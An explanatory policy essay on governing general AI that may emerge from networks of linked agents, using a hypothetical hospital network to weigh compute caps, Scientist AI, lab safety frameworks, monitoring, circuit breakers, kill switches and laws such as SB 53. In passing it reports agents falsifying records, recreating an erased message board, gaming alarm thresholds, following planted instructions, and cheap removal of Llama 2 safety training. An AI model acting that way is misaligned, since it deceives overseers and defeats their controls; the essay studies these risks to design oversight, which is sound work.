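The simplest plan is to decide against building general AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car lacks generality, and a program that answers questions on any subject may be general and intelligent but takes no action on its own. Aguirre would leave such systems under ordinary liability, where a victim has to show that someone was at fault. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability and pay for harm however careful they had been, unless they could show that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

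Each of the hospital's 200 agents would count as narrow, but the network might not. Aguirre favours composite systems. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead, cites Drexler's services and accepts a system that is general and highly capable only as a whole, provided that people can understand how its parts work together and strictly control it. His proposal would therefore allow a planned patchwork, but it offers less help with an unplanned one, since no developer would be there to show that it was controllable. Aguirre also concedes in a note that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to raise the others.

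As a backstop, Aguirre would cap computing power, at first to 10²⁷ operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while a system runs. By his rough figures, the second limit corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a thousand firms each ran agents on 200 such chips, each firm would perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is below even the level at which he would require a report. But the network they formed would run at twice the cap. Aguirre intends the per-second limit to cover connected systems, but a regulator could apply it here only if it knew which firms' agents were part of the same network.

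The caps would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, after five years a cap would allow systems that would take almost 100 times the cap's limit to match today (2.5⁵ ≈ 98).

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world to be dangerous. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to cause bleeding in a particular patient and get a figure with the reasoning behind it. The system would have no preference about whether the patient took the drug.

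Two features of the training are supposed to achieve this, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research. First, the data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". If a discharge letter states that a patient doesn't smoke, the system learns as a fact only that the letter states this, and it still has to estimate whether the patient smokes. The system therefore learns to explain what people write, instead of imitating them and picking up their aims. Second, training never rewards the system for what happens after someone acts on its answers, so it has no incentive to slant them.

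Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a mathematical argument. They prove that, under stated conditions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and his co-authors group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and C to be small because nothing in the training steers predictors towards harm. The argument depends almost entirely on these two untested assumptions, which LawZero proposes to test by experiment.

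Much of the system is still a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. LawZero needs these resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

The most practical objection is that people can turn a predictor into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have other software carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025. They would use a second copy of the predictor as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. It could also guard ordinary agents. For example, the hospital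 might place one between the orchestrator and the pharmacy.

A guardrail that judges each action separately can still let risk build up. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If the network took 10,000 actions a day close to that limit, the hospital could expect about one harmful action a day. Bengio and colleagues also prove their result only for a single predictor, and leave for later work whether predictors remain safe when several interact.

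The hospital group can't wait for any of this, but it has a simpler option. Before launch, it could give the orchestrator a list of, say, 60 types of request and have it refuse everything else. A manager would have to sign off on each new type. This wouldn't make the network safe, but it would keep the network's scope from widening slowly without anyone noticing. The burden would fall on patients whose cases fit none of the types, because staff would have to handle those cases by hand. Managers would soon want to add a catch-all type, which would defeat the purpose of the list by letting the orchestrator accept any request.

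### Which abilities trigger which safeguards

The leading laboratories have chosen to build general systems, so their plans set out the precautions they must take before proceeding with a model that has certain abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold but stricter safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed the company to pause.

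OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High biological ability requires protection against theft and, before OpenAI releases it to outsiders, safeguards against misuse. High ability at AI self-improvement requires only protection against theft. For cybersecurity, the framework probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

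The April 2025 framework did not specify what OpenAI would do about Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI seems to have been working out the most important part of its plan at about the time it needed to use it.

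Anthropic also changed course in February 2026 with the third version of its policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had based important decisions on, and that the new design relies on flexibility.

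Flexibility has some value, since thresholds written in 2023 may fit the models of 2026 badly. But outsiders can't rely much on a plan that the developer can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. Outside review helps somewhat. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

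The thresholds in these frameworks describe what a single model can do. A developer can partly account for groups of agents by testing a model with its tools and with copies of itself, and the Hugging Face incident is a strong reason to do so. But it can't test the model alongside agents from companies it doesn't know about. The hospital group is the first organisation in a position to test its particular combination of 200 agents, and it has no framework of this kind.

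Planning for safety could involve writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and other dangerous industries already use safety cases. Aguirre wants developers of powerful AI to produce them too, including an estimate of the probability of failure and a justification for that estimate. The requirements would increase with the system's capability, from notifying a regulator to proving that the system is safe before anyone develops it.

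The hospital can't get a safety case for its network by collecting one from each supplier. Suppose every supplier shows that its agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 agents fails seriously in a year is still about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). That figure excludes failures that arise only between agents. For example, the admissions agent and the surgery agent might each order the same blood thinner for one patient, and each order would look correct by itself.

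The group would therefore have to design safeguards around what the network can do, whichever agent supplies the ability. If any chain of agents can change a prescription, a pharmacist must approve the change and the infusion pumps must enforce maximum doses. If any chain can write and run new software, that software must run on machines with no route to patients' records. The group would need both safeguards working before launch, because staff might already depend on an ability by the time an incident revealed it.

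### How to notice an ability that no single agent has

Tomašev and colleagues suggest three signs that a patchwork of agents is becoming general. The most direct is the difficulty of the tasks that coalitions of agents can complete. An examiner would give a set of hard tasks to the best single agent and then to the network, and record which ones only the network could do. The network would count as general AI only if it routinely completed such tasks across a wide range of subjects. The other two signs are how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable, tightly connected clusters appear in the record of which agents call which.

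Nobody could test every combination of agents, since 200 agents can form about 65 million different teams of four. The record of calls narrows the search to teams that actually work together.

To find a cluster, an examiner can compare the links a group of agents uses with the links it could use. The hospital's 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. If 995 of those pairs exchange messages in a typical week, the network's density is 5%. If 12 of the agents use 60 of their 66 possible links, week after week, their density is 91% and they stand out. They may just be the billing department's software. To find out, the hospital would test the 12 agents as a group on tasks that none of them should be able to do alone. Tomašev and colleagues would worry most about a sudden jump in ability that came with closer coordination and a growing share of resources.

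A cluster may also persist after all its members have changed, because operators delete, restart and copy agents, and agents create helpers of their own. Existing methods come from the study of human social networks, whose members can't be copied.

Fixed alarm levels can also be gamed. If an alarm sounds at 1,000 messages a minute and slows down whoever set it off, agents rewarded for speed may learn to send 990. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the levels secret and vary them, as auditors do. But honest suppliers would not know the levels either, and the hospital would find it harder to explain why it had cut off their agents.

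None of this has been put into practice. Nobody has established how hard the tasks would have to be, or how dense a cluster would have to be, before people should treat a network as general. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no such threshold and that overseers may have to watch trends instead. The hospital would then choose perhaps 100 test tasks outside its suppliers' intended uses, such as planning a ward evacuation, and run them before launch, every month afterwards, and whenever a new agent joined.

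The Hugging Face incident suggests that the signs of a cluster might be fairly easy to see, since the flood of messages and the coordinating agent would have stood out in any record of who contacted whom. But OpenAI staff found the message board in June and let the evaluation continue. Detecting a cluster is of little use unless someone has already decided what people must do when they find one.

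### How linked systems are built

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the rules of the market in which agents deal with one another, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and regulation from outside. They don't expect any layer to be enough on its own, but they hope that another will stop what gets past one. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the agents, the monitors and the judges all run on one model, they may all miss the same problems.

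**Gated environments.** The first layer would begin by denying agents direct access to the internet, bank accounts and critical equipment. A gateway would record every message in or out and could refuse any of them. The hospital's ordering agent could send an order form to an approved supplier but do nothing else outside the group.

Any useful channel out of such an environment can also leak. If the order form has a box for comments, an agent could use it to send out a patient's details or to give instructions to the supplier's agent. If the hospital removes the box, the agent can't explain that a child needs an unusual size of tube. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and don't claim to have solved it. They recommend trying several designs on narrow, easily controlled uses first.

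They would also have people check important outputs before they take effect, although they doubt that this can work at high volume. Suppose each of the 200 agents takes 500 actions a day, and 2% of those 100,000 actions need approval. At three minutes each, the 2,000 approvals take 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. If the traffic grows tenfold and the staff does not, each approval gets 18 seconds. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes how competition could force people to delegate until their role is just clicking "yes, go ahead".

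A hospital could slow that decline by requiring approval only for irreversible actions and checking a sample of the rest. It could also insert deliberate mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they show security staff fake images of weapons.

**Identities and roles.** Each agent would have a cryptographic key, and a central directory would link that key to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The agent would sign its messages with the key, so recipients could look up who was answerable for them. If an agent created another agent, the new one would have the same owner. Websites already prove their identity similarly with digital certificates, but a general directory of agents and their owners is still a proposal. The directory would identify an owner for each agent in a network, but not for the network as a whole. In the hospital's case, the group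 owns the whole network, but nobody would own a network that formed in an open market.

An agent's registered role would determine which tools and data it could use, just as hospitals already limit staff access to records by role. Tomašev and colleagues also propose barriers between groups of agents. For example, an agent that runs code could call one that reads patient data only through a slow, closely monitored gateway. These barriers would deliberately remove some combinations of agents that might produce new abilities, including useful ones.

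**Circuit breakers** are automatic rules that slow or stop activity when a measure such as message volume, one group's share of the computing power, or the rate at which agents create new tools passes a limit. The response would escalate from slowing a single agent to pausing all nonessential activity. Financial exchanges have used circuit breakers for years, and the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash shows that they can work. However, exchanges can monitor prices, while a network of agents has no single number that reliably indicates trouble.

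An agent can harm others without noticing. If it fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, other agents' searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging a fee that rises with the similarity between a new entry and the old ones, so that an agent whose entry is 95% redundant pays a lot. They also consider a tiny charge on every message. At a tenth of a penny per message, a job that takes 200 messages would cost 20 pence more, while an agent that sent a million messages to wear down its opponent in a negotiation would pay £1,000.

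Whoever sets the fee needs to know how much harm each action does, and that knowledge is usually scattered among the people affected. A second radiologist's report on a scan may be almost identical to the first and useful only because it agrees, so a fee on redundancy would penalise second opinions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each problem would need its own way of estimating what information is worth. But their economic case for many agents is that knowledge is dispersed and no central system can use it all, which is also an argument against having a central office set charges. Such an office would probably do best to charge only for things it can measure, such as computing time.

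**Bonds.** Before an agent could accept a high-stakes job, its owner would have to deposit money. If an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Suppose a supplier saves £20,000 by leaving out safety checks and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If losing the bond is the only penalty, the bond deters the supplier only if

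0.1 × bond > £20,000

so it must be more than £200,000. A large company can leave that much on deposit for years, but a small one may not be able to. Bonds high enough to deter carelessness could therefore leave the market to a few big suppliers, which would increase the risk of shared faults. Builders have long posted bonds of this kind, but Tomašev and colleagues want an AI system to judge misconduct, which is much less familiar.

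Bonds and certificates partly address the problem that safer agents cost more and so lose business. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. The hospital group can refuse to connect uncertified agents, because it is a single buyer and suffers if something goes wrong. In an open market, a careless agent may harm someone other than the buyer who saved money on it, so a voluntary certificate would be less effective. Tomašev and colleagues admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate before a complex job begins.

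*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes building checks into the system so that careful agents aren't at a disadvantage. One set of agents would plan a job, a second would carry it out, and a third would judge the result before anyone could use it. Ruan supports the proposal with a worked design for a financial settlement between countries but no live trial, and the design relies on a digital token from Ruan's own organisation.

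The second layer covers the agents themselves. Each would have to pass periodic tests against hostile inputs, run inside its own enclosure, and stop when an authorised person told it to. It would also have to resist instructions that an attacker had planted in the documents it reads. One promising defence, a research system called CaMeL, uses a separate program to control where data may go. If the hospital's letter-writing agent followed a planted instruction, that program could still prevent it from sending records outside the group.

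For the third layer, Tomašev and colleagues want trained overseers who are independent of the market's participants, and teams that try to break groups of agents as well as individual ones. Investigators would also need logs that nobody can alter afterwards. Since the agents at OpenAI falsified some of their records, the hospital should keep its logs where agents can only add new lines.

The fourth layer consists of liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements, all of which depend on governments. It also has to protect the other three layers. A company that gained control of the central directory, the brakes or the common pool of bonds could switch them off or use them against rivals, and so could the network itself. Tomašev and colleagues see a tension here but offer no specific remedy beyond keeping the overseers accountable. They also acknowledge that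 many of their measures "are yet to be fully developed in practice". The measures with a track record, such as access by role and trading halts, come from settings where people understood the system they were protecting.

### Who can halt the network, and how it restarts

Switching off an agent doesn't stop the work it has handed to others. If the hospital's ordering agent has ordered 5,000 syringes from a supplier's agent, the order continues after the hospital's agent is switched off. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to keep track of every task an agent has started or passed on, so that an overseer can stop them all. They would also let some automated monitors halt agents, because people may react too slowly.

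Aguirre proposes AI chips that would run only for a short, licensed period and then need new permission, so that withholding permission would stop the model. Permission could require signatures from several authorities, so that no single authority could control the system. Phones already have the underlying security features, but no one has used them to govern AI on a large scale. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order a halt when an AI system endangers the public.

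The hospital could manage with simpler rules. Any senior doctor or engineer on duty could stop the network alone, but restarting it would take one of each. The table gives possible triggers with illustrative limits.

| What happens | What stops | What has to happen before it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator completes a type of request that isn't on its list | All requests of that type | Managers approve the type in writing, or engineers block it |
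| A prescription changes without a pharmacist's approval | Every agent that can affect prescriptions | Pharmacists check all recent changes, and engineers find the route |
| The network passes 20 test tasks that it failed a month earlier | Links among the agents involved | Examiners test the group as a unit and revise the safety case |
| Messages reach five times their normal level within ten minutes | All agents that aren't needed for urgent care | Engineers identify the cause |
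| A message arrives from an agent with no registered owner | That agent and every task it started | Investigators establish who created it |

A halt can harm patients, so the group would have to decide in advance how each agent should stop. An infusion pump should finish a safe dose and sound an alarm, while a booking system can freeze. Staff would need a way to do urgent work by telephone and on paper, and they would have to practise it, perhaps by running one hospital without the network for four hours every few months. These drills would cost money and annoy staff, but without them staff would gradually lose the ability to work this way, and eventually nobody would be willing to shut the agents down.

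False alarms create a similar pressure. If the network often stops for no good reason, managers will raise the limits until it hardly ever stops. Tomašev and colleagues want a safe way to resume activity if a halt proves unwarranted. After a circuit breaker trips, full operation would resume only once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

The July outage at OpenAI shows the value of a diagnosis, because erasing the message board only led the agents to make another. Restarting the same agents with the same incentives is likely to bring back the same behaviour. A better plan would be to save the logs, then give the agents read-only access to data, then reconnect one hospital, and wait some days before reconnecting the others.

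The group's switch works only on its own 200 agents. It can cut the connection to a supplier's agent, but it can't stop that agent from dealing with other hospitals. If the fault lay in a model that several groups used, each would have to discover it separately, unless they had agreed beforehand to warn one another.

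## How funding, standards and law steer development

The hospital group can write rules for its own network, but it has to build it from whatever models and protocols exist. Investors, standards bodies, AI developers and legislatures all influence what exists by making some kinds of AI cheaper or easier to build than others. None of them controls the outcome, but each can affect whether general AI is more likely to arrive as one model or as many linked systems.

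### Path dependence

A technology is path-dependent if early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Email is an example. SMTP, the protocol that carries it, dates from 1982, when the network connected a few hundred computers, mostly at universities and government laboratories. A sender could put any return address on a message, and SMTP had no way to check it. This did little harm while most users belonged to a small community.

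By the time junk mail and fraud became serious problems, millions of people depended on SMTP, and a fix required changes to both senders' and receivers' systems. Suppose 1% of senders sign their messages. A mail provider that rejected unsigned messages would lose 99% of its customers' genuine mail, so it accepts them, and the other senders have little reason to start signing. Engineers had published workable ways to authenticate senders by 2007, but Google and Yahoo, which run enough mailboxes to impose a rule, did not require bulk senders to use them until 2024.

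So path dependence makes change more expensive but not impossible, and it may leave only a few very large organisations able to make the change.

### Does anyone's choice matter?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Critics reply that society's desires come first. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of companies developing new drugs because people want treatments.

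Allan Dafoe's 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism* defends a moderate form of determinism, a view that scholars mostly mention in order to dismiss. Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Over a year in one laboratory, a researcher sees people making choices that could have gone otherwise, while a comparison of many countries over centuries shows the same useful technologies spreading almost everywhere. He attributes this spread to economic and military competition, in which societies that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that adopt it. Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign technology for two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853, the country acquired railways, telegraphs and a modern navy within a few decades.

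If Dafoe is right, institutions probably have little influence over whether anyone builds very capable AI, but more over what form it takes. Email would have been about as useful with or without sender checks, so a few engineers could decide whether to include them, because competition did not. The same may be true of whether AI agents carry proof of who owns them. But if a safer design costs a third more to run, competition will tend to eliminate it unless a rule binds all the competitors.

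Belief that a technology is inevitable can also affect its development. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to think of certain technologies as unavoidable, and extends the question to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". When the head of Alibaba calls AGI a certainty, for example, he gives investors a reason to fund it and legislators a reason not to bother resisting.

### What the money is buying

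Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI, and much of it goes on chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even so, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

The same servers can train one enormous model or run a million small agents, so owning the chips doesn't commit a company to any particular kind of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share is probably still under half when the laboratories at Google and Meta are included, though the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. For now, much of the capacity is available for other companies' models and agents.

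The return that investors need is a better guide to what they are funding. Suppose that $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years and that investors want 10% a year. In billions of dollars, the equipment then has to earn this much annually, after electricity and wages:

1,000 × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) ≈ 264

A billion subscribers would have to pay $22 a month to produce that sum, and another year of spending at the same rate would require as much again. A model that could do most office work might have a market of that size, but no fraud detector or translation program does, so funding on this scale favours general-purpose models.

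Funding also favours connecting AI systems. A developer that needs a lot of revenue will sell access to anyone who will pay, and many of the customers will build agents. If the revenue doesn't come, the owners of the servers may rent them out cheaply, much as telecoms companies sold off surplus fibre-optic capacity after the dot-com crash. Cheap computing would make it easier to run agents in numbers that nobody could afford today.

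The think tank CNAS expected rising costs to leave a few companies at the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly. At the trends it measured, the cost of training a model to a given level fell about a thousandfold in five years. A system that cost $1 billion to train would then cost $1 million five years later, which a hospital group could afford. These costs therefore seem to encourage single general models at the frontier and large populations of cheaper systems behind it.

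### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic and Google each fully controlled their own protocol at first. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Engineers, many of them from technology companies, now develop both specifications in public, which makes it harder for one company to shape a protocol to its own advantage. But most of the companies involved benefit from more connections between agents, and the people whom a badly connected network might harm are not represented.

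The 2025 versions of the protocols included some safety features, most of which depended on the goodwill of whoever used them.

| Protocol | What it includes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A login system for remote servers | It is optional |
| MCP | Labels that mark a tool as, for example, destructive | The tool's supplier writes the labels |
| MCP | Advice to let a person refuse a tool call | The protocol can't enforce it |
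| A2A | Digital signatures on agent cards | They can show who issued a card, but not whether the agent is competent |
| A2A | Requests to cancel a task | The other agent may be unable to comply |

Neither protocol had a directory of agents' legal owners, a record that followed a job from one agent to the next, or a way to pause a whole network. Tomašev and colleagues want all three. If an insurer cancels a repair through A2A, the request goes to the garage's agent, which may already have ordered a windscreen from a third company's agent. The insurer has no standard way to find out about that order or stop it.

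Ruan cites a benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84% of the time across ten kinds of deployment. Ruan's organisation is promoting its own alternative, and better protocols would not stop every such attack, since many exploit weaknesses in the models. The figure still suggests that optional safeguards aren't enough.

The protocols are now at the stage email was at in the 1980s. Adding a compulsory field for the owner's identity would be easy while few companies depend on agents run by strangers, but very expensive later. If the standards bodies leave it out, a handful of cloud companies might eventually require it, as Google and Yahoo did for email.

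Shared protocols favour linked systems over isolated ones, but they don't especially favour narrow systems. A general-purpose model gains the most from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because it can read the description of an unfamiliar tool and work out how to use it, which a narrow system such as a fraud detector can't do.

### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and then can't control the copies that spread. Publishing weights is an extreme form of path dependence because no amount of money can undo it.

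Whether a developer keeps a model's weights private or publishes them matters most when someone finds a fault. Suppose a model tends to follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A developer that kept the weights private can correct every copy on its own servers, while one that published them can only release a corrected file and ask people to switch. If 95% of 10,000 users switch, 500 will still run the faulty version, some because they prefer it. Users can also remove safeguards themselves. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid most of the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200.

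Open weights also have advantages for safety. Outside researchers can examine a model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. A wider choice of models may reduce the shared faults that make networks fragile. And because users have their own copies, a laboratory can't disrupt much of the economy by withdrawing a model.

Open release favours the patchwork route to general AI, since it lets thousands of companies adapt a model to their own work and connect the results. It also makes that route harder to govern, because there may be no supplier who could act in an emergency when companies run their own copies, as there would be if they rented agents from a few suppliers.

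### What brings a system under the law

The main laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to California's SB 53.

| Law | Basic trigger | Trigger for heavier duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
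| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A model that can competently do a wide range of tasks | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Documentation for all; risk assessment, incident reports and security for the heavier category |
| California's SB 53 | A foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Developer's revenue above $500 million | Reports on new models and serious incidents; a published safety framework from large developers |
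| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which the National Law Review summarizes as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to an earlier draft excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department now recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to a state notice, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

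If 1,000 suppliers each used 2 × 10²³ operations to train a specialised model, the total would be 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's threshold and 20 times the EU's. But neither law adds up the operations of separate developers, and each model would fall short of the EU threshold by a factor of 50 and of California's by a factor of 500. A company that linked these models into a network would have trained nothing itself, so it wouldn't be a frontier developer under SB 53, whatever its revenue or the network's capabilities.

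The European Commission can place a model below the computing threshold in the more heavily regulated category, for instance because it has very many users, but this power applies to one model at a time. Another part of the AI Act comes closer to covering combined systems, because it regulates systems by their use, whatever computing power went into them. Software that prices health insurance or selects job applicants counts as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses does not include settling storm claims, which a network of systems might do, and it has no entry for general capability.

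A more realistic network would use a leading general-purpose model as its orchestrator. The laws would then require that model's developer to assess it and report serious incidents, but the insurer that gave the model 300 tools would have no corresponding duty to find out what the model could do with them.

### Single models below the threshold

A compute threshold can also miss the kind of model it was meant to catch. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The models below that figure include some that advanced the frontier. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the count covers reinforcement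 learning as well as the initial training on text.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. It applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on the post thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably exceed it. But the law's duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above the threshold. A new company whose models were all as efficient as the smaller Claudes would have no duties under the law. In Europe, any of these models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train would still fall into the more heavily regulated category.

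More efficient training will probably widen the gap. The same commenter guesses that training methods new in 2026 achieve about three times as much with the same computation. If so, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the old methods would need only 10²⁶ with the new ones, and would no longer exceed the threshold.

As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed any fixed threshold for training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exempt more models that achieve high capability with less compute.

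*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already advised regulators to update such thresholds and combine them with other measures. One possible measure is pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same loss could have very different capabilities. It would be even less useful for a network of systems, which has no single loss to measure.

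### Regulating companies, systems or deployers

One alternative is to regulate companies by how much they spend. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that such a company could devote to research and make it wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

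A spending trigger would work well for efficient models, since a company can't escape it by using less computation for each one. But it would not catch a patchwork of systems from many suppliers. If 1,000 suppliers each spent $20 million on research, they would spend $20 billion in total, and none would come near the limit.

Regulators could instead look at whole systems. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, sets up independent verification organisations. The California Assembly's analysis describes them as able to assess "a system or model", so in principle one of these organisations could examine the insurer's network as a unit. Technology trade associations opposed the bill. Verification would also be difficult because a network's membership keeps changing and someone has to decide where the system ends.

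Legal duties on deployers, the companies that put AI to use, would fit the unplanned route best, because linking systems creates the new ability. A law might require any company whose orchestrator accepts open-ended requests to test the whole network and keep a way to stop it. But this would cover a huge number of companies, most of them harmless, and few could inspect the models they rent. It would also fail in an open market, where each company deploys only its own agents. A narrower duty might apply only when agents from several owners can take irreversible actions, such as moving large sums of money.

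California may try a combination of these. In November 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that they would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Applying standards to all companies would remove the problem of thresholds. But a shutdown order works only if the recipient can carry it out, and the developer of one model can't shut down a whole market of AI systems.

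Others would keep the law narrow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope, as long as California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

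That is a reasonable defence of a modest first law, but SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, and it has already failed to require a report on the best evidence so far of what an unplanned group of agents can do. The state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Lowering this threshold would cost companies much less than most of the other proposals.

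### One project or several

Governments could also steer development by deciding how many organisations try to build general AI. Some proposals would merge the leading Western laboratories into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

The safety argument for a merger is that a single project has no Western rival to race against, so it can test for longer. More projects also mean more chances for one of them to make a disastrous mistake. If each project had an independent 5% chance of making one, the risk would be 5% with one project and about 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵). This comparison holds only if a merged project would be no more careless than a separate one. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competitors also examine each other's systems and may compete to look responsible. They add that regulation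 could restrain a race between companies without merging them.

It is also unclear whether a merger would calm the race with China. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. Slowing down at the crucial moment would also be politically hard for a project created to beat China.

A merged project might be slower than separate ones despite its extra computing power, since it would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. It is also unclear whether merging would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but its model would be a much more attractive target for theft.

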